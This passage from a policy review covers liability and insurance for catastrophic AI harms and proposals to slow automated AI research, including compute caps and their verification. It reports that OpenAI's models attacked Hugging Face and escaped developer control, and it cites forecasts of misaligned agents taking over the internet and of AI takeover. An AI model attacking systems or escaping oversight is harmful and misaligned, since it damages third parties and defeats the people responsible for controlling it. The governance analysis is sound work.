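The hospital must prove causation under either rule, which again raises the problem of marginal risk. A civil claimant usually must show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. If such attacks succeed 10% of the time without the model and 15% with it, the model accounts for only a third of the successes. Every victim could lose in court, and the developer would pay nothing for a model that increased successful attacks by half. With statistical evidence alone, victims would win only if the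 model more than doubled the success rate. Records of the attackers' conversations with the model could provide stronger evidence, but the developer of an open-weight model usually has none.

Bengio and colleagues add that model developers, application builders and users share responsibility for what a system does.

Negligence also lets developers limit their liability by keeping industry standards low, because courts in practice tend to compare a company's conduct with the best practices of its industry (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). Strict liability removes this incentive but can make companies too cautious. According to *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), this danger is greatest when a technology is new and uncertain. For example, a developer that pays for all the harm from a biology model, but earns only a fraction of the value of the medicines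 it helps discover, may withhold the model even if it would do more good than harm.

### Harms larger than the company

The economist Steven Shavell showed that companies disregard any liability beyond their assets, because they cannot pay more than they own. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. Society's expected loss is $1 billion a year, but the developer's is only $100 million. A safeguard that costs $300 million a year and halves the risk would save society $500 million a year but the developer only $50 million, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it.

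The table shows how several remedies would change what this developer expects to pay, assuming fair insurance prices and four rivals with the same assets.

| Arrangement | Developer's expected yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Liability alone | $100 million |
| Compulsory insurance of $20 billion | $120 million |
| Punitive damages of $18 billion for each near miss | $1 billion |
| Liability shared among five developers | $100 million, plus $400 million for its rivals |
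| Free public backstop | $100 million |
| Public backstop with a premium based on risk | $1 billion |

Compulsory insurance does little here because the loss is so large. Trout estimates that even the most heavily insured companies have no more than about $20 billion of cover. The US property and casualty insurance industry has about $1.1 trillion of spare capital, so one $1 trillion disaster would use up nearly all of it. Insurance matters more for a start-up. For a developer with $1 billion in assets, a $20 billion policy would raise the expected cost from $1 million to $21 million.

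Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, has proposed punitive damages for near misses, which would make a company pay for risking a catastrophe while it still has the money. If the developer has a 5% chance of a near miss each year, an $18 billion penalty adds $900 million to its expected annual cost and closes the gap. But a court would have to estimate how close the near miss came to a catastrophe. The US Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation are constitutional, and $18 billion is 1,800 times the damage from a $10 million incident. The penalty would also give companies a strong reason to hide near misses, which is what leniency for reporting is meant to prevent.

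Shared liability gives each developer a reason to monitor its rivals, since it would have to help pay for their disasters. That incentive has little effect unless developers can inspect one another's work and penalise carelessness.

A 1957 US law on nuclear accidents combines several of these remedies. Plant owners must carry private insurance, and all of them contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own policy covers. The law also caps the industry's total liability, and Congress would have to decide who pays for anything above the cap. A similar cap for AI would leave the incentive problem in place unless the government charged developers for the risk it took on. Trout cites the US oil spill fund as a warning. The fund gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel, so careful companies pay the same rate as careless ones.

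Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, which did not fund his research. He favours a narrow mandate requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks with one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual they own together. He would bar them from using pure captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because a captive is not independent enough to restrain its parent. A single insurer would also keep the benefits of its safety research, which competitors could otherwise exploit. However, he acknowledges that under negligence law a monopoly insurer might prefer low industry standards, since higher ones would make its customers easier to sue. A mutual owned by a few developers would have the same incentive.

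### What insurers covered and excluded in 2026

Until recently, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses because they did not mention AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes the end of this "silent" cover. In January 2026, the organisation that drafts standard US policy forms introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI. Lyons explains that a single faulty AI system can produce thousands of identical claims at once, and that insurers have little loss history on which to base prices.

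Nobody yet knew in July how many insurers would use the AI exclusion forms, according to Carrier Management (2026). Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that some insurers exclude AI from all general liability cover, while others exclude it only from cover for personal and advertising injury. For policies that protect directors and professionals, the insurer Berkley wrote an "absolute" exclusion that applies to any actual or alleged use, development or deployment of AI. Jones Day (2026) notes that cyber or property insurance may still pay when an AI failure interrupts a business.

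Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* mentions policies from Munich Re and from Armilla, a start-up working with Lloyd's. These mainly help businesses that use AI. Developers need far more cover than they can get. OpenAI had secured up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to a press report summarised by Carrier Management (2025), although one source said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.03% of a $1 trillion loss. According to Asianet Newsable, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that became a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

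According to Trout, existing insurance policies also almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Most of the economy is therefore uninsured against the disasters that frontier AI policy is meant to prevent.

An exclusion can make a business more careful, because the business has to pay for its own losses. But it also removes the insurer that might have inspected the business or demanded better safeguards.

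### Pricing disasters that have never happened

When there are no past losses to study, insurers could use a method that Carpenter and colleagues call dark speculation. Underwriters estimate the probability and cost of disaster stories that others have written. An agency, which could be a public body, a charity or an insurer, supplies the first story. While the underwriters study it, they watch for real events and update their estimates. The agency combines the results into an overall estimate of risk, publishes the estimate with the story, and starts again with a new story.

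The combined estimate is a sum over all the scenarios:

expected yearly loss = sum of (yearly frequency × average loss)

For example, a scenario that has a 0.2% chance of happening each year and would cause a $50 billion loss adds $100 million to the expected annual loss. If analysts who do not write scenarios have a 30% chance of thinking of this one, they count $30 million of it on average and miss the other $70 million. Carpenter and colleagues call this shortfall the bias of the unspeculative analyst.

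However, Carpenter and colleagues measure the bias against their own method's estimate, not against the true risk. If the true frequency in the example were 0.01%, the true expected loss would be $5 million, and the unspeculative analysts' $30 million would be closer to it than the underwriters' $100 million. In their model, they assume that errors in the underwriters' loss estimates average out to zero. They recognise that frightened underwriters could exaggerate a risk, and rely on separating them from the storytellers to reduce this danger.

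The method is most likely to add information about losses. It is modelled on a US terrorism exercise in which insurers mainly estimate what an attack would cost them. An insurer can look up which buildings it covers near a particular street corner, and it could similarly count how many of its customers depend on one AI model. Scenarios can also help identify where someone could interrupt a disaster. One example, about a chemical attack on the New York subway, includes a proposal to monitor requests to AI models so that security agencies can act before the attack.

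A detailed story helps much less with estimating frequency. The chance of a bomb at one corner on one morning is tiny, so underwriters must judge how many similar attacks the story represents. If several stories overlap, they may count the same danger twice. Carpenter and colleagues also treat catastrophes as independent, although they acknowledge that one attack can lead to others. They also acknowledge that a misaligned AI system might choose a method nobody had imagined.

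There is some evidence that underwriters can estimate rare risks. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, which proved the right order of magnitude. The latest government report at the time had estimated once in 20,000. But insurers did not foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion, or the business losses from pandemic lockdowns. Nuclear reactors also change much more slowly than AI models.

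A simple test would be to have several underwriting teams independently estimate how often the same scenario would occur. If their estimates differed by a factor of 100, the average would be a guess, however precise it looked. Their estimates of the size of the loss might still be useful, for example in deciding how much cover a mandate should require.

### Evidence from other industries

Trout cites workers' compensation as a success. US states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell 50% between 1926 and 1945. The timing fits his explanation, but factories changed in many other ways over that period, and the figures include no comparison group.

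A study of underground fuel tanks by Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011), which Trout also cites, is more convincing because it draws on a policy change. When one US state stopped paying for clean-ups and tank owners had to buy private insurance priced by risk, costly leaks fell by more than 20%. However, fuel tanks leak often enough for insurers to learn which ones are dangerous, while AI catastrophes are too rare for insurers to learn from them in the same way.

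Liability has sometimes made it harder for companies to learn from cyberattacks. After some attacks, insurers provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that had been attacked, because written findings could become evidence of negligence. Trout concludes that liability needs to be paired with disclosure rules. His argument is partly a reply to the scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that insurers will price AI cover in ways that make companies safer.

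### Lawsuits and legal proposals

AI lawsuits in the United States increased by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a study by the broker Gallagher, cited in Carrier Management. Most of them are about issues such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, but the sums can still be large. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books and is reportedly using some of its own funds to do so, according to EconoFact.

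Cases about deaths are more relevant to severe harm. The parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT are suing OpenAI. In a similar case against the chatbot company Character.AI, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge ruled in May 2025 that the app could count as a product for some of the claims. The ruling helps claimants who argue that a chatbot's design is defective, but it does not settle whether a developer is liable when a user attacks someone else.

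Legislators could settle that question, but few have tried. SB 1047 would have made developers more clearly liable for certain catastrophes, and the Senate negotiators' draft includes a duty to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have let courts presume causation in some cases unless the defendant disproved it.

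Another proposal described in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* would protect government-certified companies from most lawsuits and apply strict liability to uncertified AI. This would give developers more certainty, but officials would again have to know which precautions are best, and one of liability's main attractions is that it doesn't require this. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers private insurance for potential victims more efficient than strict liability. Such insurance would compensate victims but give developers no reason to prevent harm.

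### Whether liability acts too late

Critics of liability object that a court can act only after a catastrophe, when compensation may be impossible and the company may be bankrupt. Supporters reply that the prospect of a future judgment leads companies to adopt safeguards now.

The reply is sound for harms that a company can afford to compensate and a claimant can prove. For a catastrophe, a developer's expected liability can be far smaller than the expected harm. The developer with $100 billion in assets expects to pay $100 million a year, compared with an expected loss to society of $1 billion, even if it estimates the risk correctly and is certain to lose in court. If its leaders think the risk is ten times smaller, and victims have only a 30% chance of winning, its expected payment falls to $3 million. There would be no lawsuit after a disaster that destroyed the courts or killed everyone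 who could sue.

Some leaders may not respond much to expected costs. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, because they believe the race to build advanced AI will shape humanity's future. To his surprise, he concluded that companies' limited assets were not the industry's main problem. That conclusion applies to a $20 billion liability, which the largest technology companies could pay, but not to a $1 trillion one.

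Insurance could make liability a stronger deterrent by turning a possible future judgment into a yearly premium. Trout expects that insurers willing to cover such new risks would charge more than 10% of the policy limit, or over $2 billion a year for $20 billion of cover, which even the most confident executive would notice. But the premium would encourage safety only if insurers could tell careful developers from careless ones and charge the careful ones less, and in 2026 insurers were unwilling to sell developers much cover for catastrophes.

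## Proposals to slow automated AI research

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By September it had 1,386 signatures. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could learn to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

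The signatories wanted the option of a slowdown, not an immediate one, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives also signed. OpenAI responded that the world might need to pace frontier development at some point, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) cites Sam Altman as saying that the Hugging Face attack had already led OpenAI to pause its own model training. A developer can therefore stop by itself after an accident, but the signatories wanted to be able to slow down before one.

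### From a six-month pause to pacing

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called on AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is about research on models, but governments could also have spent six months in 2023 developing ways to verify a slowdown, which they still lack.

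*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes a pause, which halts progress and later resumes it, from pacing, which adjusts its speed to what institutions can handle. Leicht complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. The main proposals differ widely.

| Proposal | What it would limit | When it would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At once, for at least six months |
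| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Computing power for capability research, the models that help with research, or monthly risk | At the latest, when AI can fully automate coding |
| Amodei, September 2026 | The rate of unchecked progress, through common standards | Evaluators at once, agreements when possible |
| *AI 2040*, a US–China agreement | Progress towards superintelligence, which would arrive in 2040 instead of 2030 | Before AI research runs out of control |
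| IFP | Only the research activities likely to pose severe risks | If AI research crosses a set threshold |

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, made the most detailed proposals for US law. Its *How to pace the US frontier* starts with a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their computing power to serve customers. They could then resume research under one of two kinds of limit. The first would reserve, for example, 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for capability research, which makes models more powerful. Companies would have to publish their safety research, so any company that secretly used that share to improve capabilities would be helping its competitors.

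The second kind of limit would bar companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. This rule would have little effect if AI barely speeds up research, so people who doubt that it will would have less reason to oppose the rule. If AI progress doubled in speed, a nine-month-old model would be as far behind the frontier as an 18-month-old model was before.

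The group's preferred final system is a ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. In its worked example, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top human experts at almost everything. The chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75% at full speed and about 40% with the ceiling. With three companies each at 1% a month, the total risk reaches 40% in about 17 months. If pacing stretched the period to 30 months, the same ceiling would allow a total risk of 60%. Keeping the total at 40% would require an average of about 0.57% per company per month, and nobody can currently measure the difference between that and 1%.

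Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic has since let in. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He notes that some of this coordination would need government support for legal reasons. Competition law is one obstacle, because rivals that agree to delay their products can look like a cartel. The last step is an agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent possible and verifiable.

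A treaty could provide much more time. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario the group offers as a recommendation and not a prediction, US and Chinese action delays superintelligence by a decade. The group estimates that US pacing alone could gain a year or so at most. But unused chips would pile up during a long agreement, and if it collapsed, companies could use them all at once and make very fast progress.

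### Whether AI research is close to full automation

IFP examined the letter's three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that automation would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace that research is a good response. It found the most evidence for the first claim. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, and a simple forecasting model from METR predicts that AI will be able to do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

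Researchers need engineering skill to write and run experiments, and judgment about which ones are worth trying. There is stronger evidence that AI models have the engineering skill than the judgment. The length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, has been doubling about every seven months. Anthropic's models also outperform people at speeding up model training when both have the same time limit.

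On judgment, IFP cites an Anthropic project in which AI models proposed and tested ideas for an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. The result is impressive, but it covers only one problem and two people, and Anthropic, which ran the comparison, sells the models.

Automating most research tasks would not necessarily make research proportionally faster. Suppose 40% of the time in a research project is spent waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips. Even if AI did all the other work instantly, the project would be only 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times as fast. IFP also considers it possible that full automation would only maintain the current rate of progress, for example because useful data runs short or skills learned on checkable problems do not transfer to messier ones.

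### Whether progress has already sped up

IFP reports that, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR's main estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models comes from Anthropic's own version of an Epoch AI index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

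| What METR compared | Speed relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The two organisations disagree less than their headlines suggest. Epoch AI looked at the industry in August, while METR's main estimate concerns one company in October and includes unreleased models. If the industry sped up by a factor of 1.4 in October 2025, by August it would have made only four months more progress than on the old trend (14 months' worth instead of 10), a difference small enough that benchmarks could easily miss it.

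METR offers two explanations for why its estimate falls when it includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the improvement since then, or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks. The first explanation would weaken the evidence that Anthropic has sped up, but the second would not.

METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. He also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to more complex work.

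Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking most of this reasoning. METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it. Publishing this evidence might have left readers uncertain too, but they could have judged whether "about twice" was a fair summary.

Anthropic's statements show how much the wording matters. In August, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version of the same report and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

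In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

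This is a problem for any policy that takes effect at a threshold. If METR's suspicion was right, a rule that relied on the company's own declaration would have taken effect almost four months late. With progress twice as fast as before, that delay equals almost eight months of progress at the earlier rate.

### Whether automation is dangerous and pacing would help

IFP identifies two ways automated research could increase risk. It could bring dangerous capabilities sooner, leaving less time to prepare defences, and it could reduce people's role in checking new models. Either could make cyberattacks, biological attacks or loss of control more likely. A company could also gain too much power if its internal models became far more capable than those available to the public.

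IFP calls these risks plausible but hard to evaluate. The Hugging Face attack is evidence that a company can lose control of models during development, but not that automated research caused the loss of control. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned group of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This personal forecast is useful because people will be able to check it by September 2027.

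The third claim is the hardest to test because "pacing" covers many policies. IFP's version begins by identifying dangerous research activities and setting thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and chips from those activities to safety research, stronger defences or wider use of existing AI. AI progress could still be much faster under this policy than it is now. IFP recommends starting with steps that would be useful even if the risk proves small, such as a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI.

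This conditional version has a clear advantage over a fixed slowdown because people who disagree about the future can still agree on what should happen in each case. But it is the least complete of the proposals on the central question, because IFP does not say how fast automated research must become before the government should act.

Even with a precise rule, the length of the delay is uncertain. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Larsen and Dean proposed capping capability research at 15% of a company's computing power. They estimated that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They thought this was most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up a longer-lasting policy.

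A simple calculation gives a similar delay. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capability research before the cap. The cap lowers this to 15%, a reduction by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total computing power doubles every six months, the amount used for capability research returns to its original level in about 12.6 months. If the total grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, as worldwide chip sales have, this takes about 19 months. A cap on the share therefore allows more capability research as companies buy more chips, unless the government keeps lowering it.

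*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) describes a model in which the length of tasks AI can do grows in proportion to the growth of computing power. In this model, if investment slowed as OpenAI's projections then implied, some AI milestones would be delayed by years, in one case by seven. But the model rules out an acceleration driven by better software alone, so it may overstate the delay in the scenario that most worries the letter's signatories.

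### Economic models of slowing down

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. It starts with shares of 50%, 5% and 45%. The speed of progress depends on the computing power used for capability research:

speed = productivity of the current model × √(share for capability research × total computing power)

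The speed scales with the square root of the research share, so halving the share cuts the speed by only about 29%. Stronger models also do research faster, so progress accelerates.

Some of the risk from AI builds up each month that a capable model is in use, and some comes with each step to a stronger model. Slowing automated AI research adds months without reducing the number of steps, so it helps only if people use the extra time to learn how to make models safer.

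Cumulative hazard, H, adds up the risk over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

In an invented example, the monthly risk adds 0.02 to the total hazard H each month for 18 months, and the steps add 0.40 in total. H is then 0.76 and P is 53%. Extending the period to 30 months without learning anything raises H to 1.00 and P to 63%. The extra year must therefore reduce H by at least 24% to offset the longer exposure. If safety research halves H to 0.50, P falls to 39%.

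In Gan's main result, moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the probability starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The cumulative hazard, H, falls by about 48% in both cases, so the drop in percentage points depends mostly on the starting probability, which Gan assumes.

If the same proportional cut applied to a starting probability of 1%, the risk would fall to about 0.52%. For a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected benefit over the whole period would be $240 billion at a starting probability of 75%, $110 billion at 25% and $4.8 billion at 1%.

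The 75% figure and the 18-month period come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months, that research becomes ten times as productive by the end of the period, and that safety research reduces all later danger by a set formula. There are no data on this last assumption. He describes the results as a conditional scenario built from judgments about risk, not as estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

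The fall from 75% to 51% comes from the benefits Gan assumes for safety research, not from slowing AI. Customers give up about 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period, but every new capability arrives on its original date. The best rule he tested that also slowed capability research lowered the probability by less than one further percentage point, so his figures offer little support for pacing.

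Taking chips for safety from capability research can do less harm than taking them from customer services. A cut to research delays the day when the company can stop that research and use the chips for customers. If customers could use those chips at once, the delay does more harm than reducing some of their services now. But if a company already spends most of its computing power on research, a small cut there causes less delay. Gan cites one frontier developer's accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, the chips for safety should come from capability research.

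Other economists have studied how much a society should spend, or how long it should wait, to reduce AI risk. Gan notes that Charles Jones examined the spending question in 2025 and raised the question of a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research. Ordinary valuations of life can justify heavy spending. At $10 million per prevented death, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US economic output per head. If the spending removed only a hundredth of that risk, it would be worth $1,000 per person, so the right amount to spend again depends on how well safety research works.

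In the model by Acemoglu and Lensman, society learns about a technology's dangers over time, so gradual adoption is best. Gan contrasts this with work by Joshua Gans, in which people learn by using the technology, which generally favours faster adoption. Both models probably apply to AI. Developers learned about jailbreaks from millions of users, but nobody should learn about loss of control by letting it happen. This favours rules that slow capability research while leaving existing models in use, as the AI Futures Project and IFP suggest.

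Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors model a race in which companies, or a single planner, choose once how to divide their resources between speed and safety. An invented example shows why companies may choose speed. Two developers each have $100 billion in assets and a 50% chance of winning a market worth $100 billion. A developer that slows down alone cuts its chance to 10% and loses $40 billion in expected revenue. If this lowers the probability of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point, the developer saves only $1 billion in expected losses, because it cannot lose more than it owns. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. But if both slowed down, each would keep its 50% chance and save $2 billion in expected losses.

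Real companies choose repeatedly and can respond to one another. The AI Futures Project suggests that trusted risk assessments could let them slow down in small steps, with each company slowing further only if the others did too. Each company would need to know what the others are doing.

### What verification would require

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost every form of pacing depends on knowing how companies use their chips. Even a rule about which models may assist with research is easy to evade if a company can do forbidden work on computers that nobody monitors.

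Larsen and Dean describe a disclosure system in which a company would record each job on its chips, including who ran it, how long it took and which model it used. People and AI systems would classify the jobs as capability research, safety research, customer service and so on. An independent auditor would check the totals before the company published them.

Classifying research as safety or capability work is likely to cause the most disputes. An experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both its safety and its commercial value. Larsen and Dean would count such work as capability research. This avoids one loophole but discourages useful safety work. The AI Futures Project's publication rule would make fine distinctions less important, but companies might then keep their best methods out of safety research to avoid revealing them.

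A company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version of the system. The full proposal, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), claims that auditors could limit the error to about 6% with additional checks. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company with a 15% cap could secretly use 21% for capability research. In Gan's model, this would speed up its progress by about 18%. An error of this size would weaken a slowdown but not make it useless. However, the 6% is a design estimate and does not come from a trial.

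Some of what enforcement would require already exists. Evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, although neither company has asked them to audit all its chips. Cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, according to research that Gan cites. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors, whistleblowers and harsh penalties would be enough to enforce US rules now, but the letter's signatories say the tools do not yet exist.

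The signatories' claims about international agreements are better supported. A government can tamper with equipment or hide whole data centres, and neither side would readily accept the other's auditors. The AI Futures Project suggests using devices to monitor the network connections between chips, and modifying data centres so they can run models but not train them. Inspectors would also have to find chips outside the agreement, and they are far from a reliable count. The top of Epoch AI's estimated range for chips smuggled into China is more than five times the bottom.

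To fill current gaps, IFP recommends that CAISI and the industry jointly develop verification technology, build places to test it and construct a fully verifiable data centre. It also recommends prizes, military and scientific research programmes, and better intelligence on foreign computing. These measures would cost little compared with a slowdown and would preserve the option of having one.

### Lost benefits

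A slowdown could delay new medical treatments as well as the dangers of AI. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI would eventually prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths a year worldwide, a one-year delay would result in about 30 million more deaths.

The delay would still break even if it lowered the probability of human extinction by about 0.37 percentage points. Preventing an epidemic that killed a million people would not be enough to justify it, even if the epidemic were otherwise certain. The case for slowing all AI progress therefore rests almost entirely on the most extreme risks, which have the weakest evidence. Narrower measures, such as gene synthesis screening, are better suited to smaller disasters.

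Supporters reply that pacing need not delay most benefits, because companies would have more chips for customers, and hospitals and laboratories have not yet made full use of existing models. This is a good answer for benefits that today's AI can already provide, but not for cures that require a stronger model. IFP adds that without a planned slowdown, an accident may lead to a crude one, such as a ban on new data centres, which would also block useful work.

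### Rivals that do not slow down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause by one company would mostly change which company was in front. A US law would solve this problem among American companies but not with China.

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at 4 to 8 months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped, because Chinese developers would no longer have new American models to copy. Slower US progress might also give American companies time to secure their models against theft. But if the catch-up estimate is right, the one-year delay that Larsen and Dean propose would eliminate roughly the whole lead.

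Parrack (2026) is more optimistic in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that the United States could slow down and later accelerate faster than China. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and this advantage increasingly translates into faster research as AI does more of the work.

The size of the American advantage under a cap would depend on how each country organises its research. If American companies used 15% of their chips for capability research and Chinese companies used 64%, a ninefold advantage would shrink to about 2.1 (9 × 15 / 64). If three American companies then divided their share equally and China combined its chips in one project, the Chinese project would have about 40% more computing power than each American company. Parrack also considers the possibility that China pools its chips and the United States cannot.

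Frelinger and Mueller propose stronger defences without any limit on the pace of AI development. These defences help regardless of who builds a dangerous model, and they require no agreement. They are less useful against a loss of control that happens too quickly for defenders to respond.

An agreement with China would answer the objection best, but it is the hardest form of pacing to achieve. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about both domestic regulation and international restraint, especially the latter, but adds that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. Public opinion is already favourable in the United States. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast (quoted in josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*). The poll did not ask whether they would accept a Chinese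 lead in return for a slowdown.

### Abuse of the power to slow AI

A government that can slow AI research can also punish companies it dislikes or reserve the best models for itself. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its preferred risk ceiling is especially vulnerable to such abuse, because an official could pressure assessors to give one company a bad score and nobody could prove bias. A limit on computing power would be less precise but harder to abuse, because it would apply equally to every frontier company and violations would be easier to establish.

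Companies could also abuse the system. A cap based on shares lets the company with the most chips do the most research, so it could protect today's leaders from smaller competitors. Amodei says coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work without giving up commercial advantage. This is part of its appeal to them, and also a reason for competition authorities to examine any agreement closely.

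Waiting until a slowdown is clearly necessary would limit these dangers for now, but it could lead to emergency powers with fewer safeguards. The AI Futures Project's members disagree about whether aggressive pacing today would be beneficial, but they all support trying a moderate version, such as a requirement to use 5% to 20% of computing power for published safety research. This trial would give the government little new power over individual companies. It would also provide the first real data on how much safety research a given amount of computing power produces and how often companies misreport their use of computing power, both of which modelers now have to assume.
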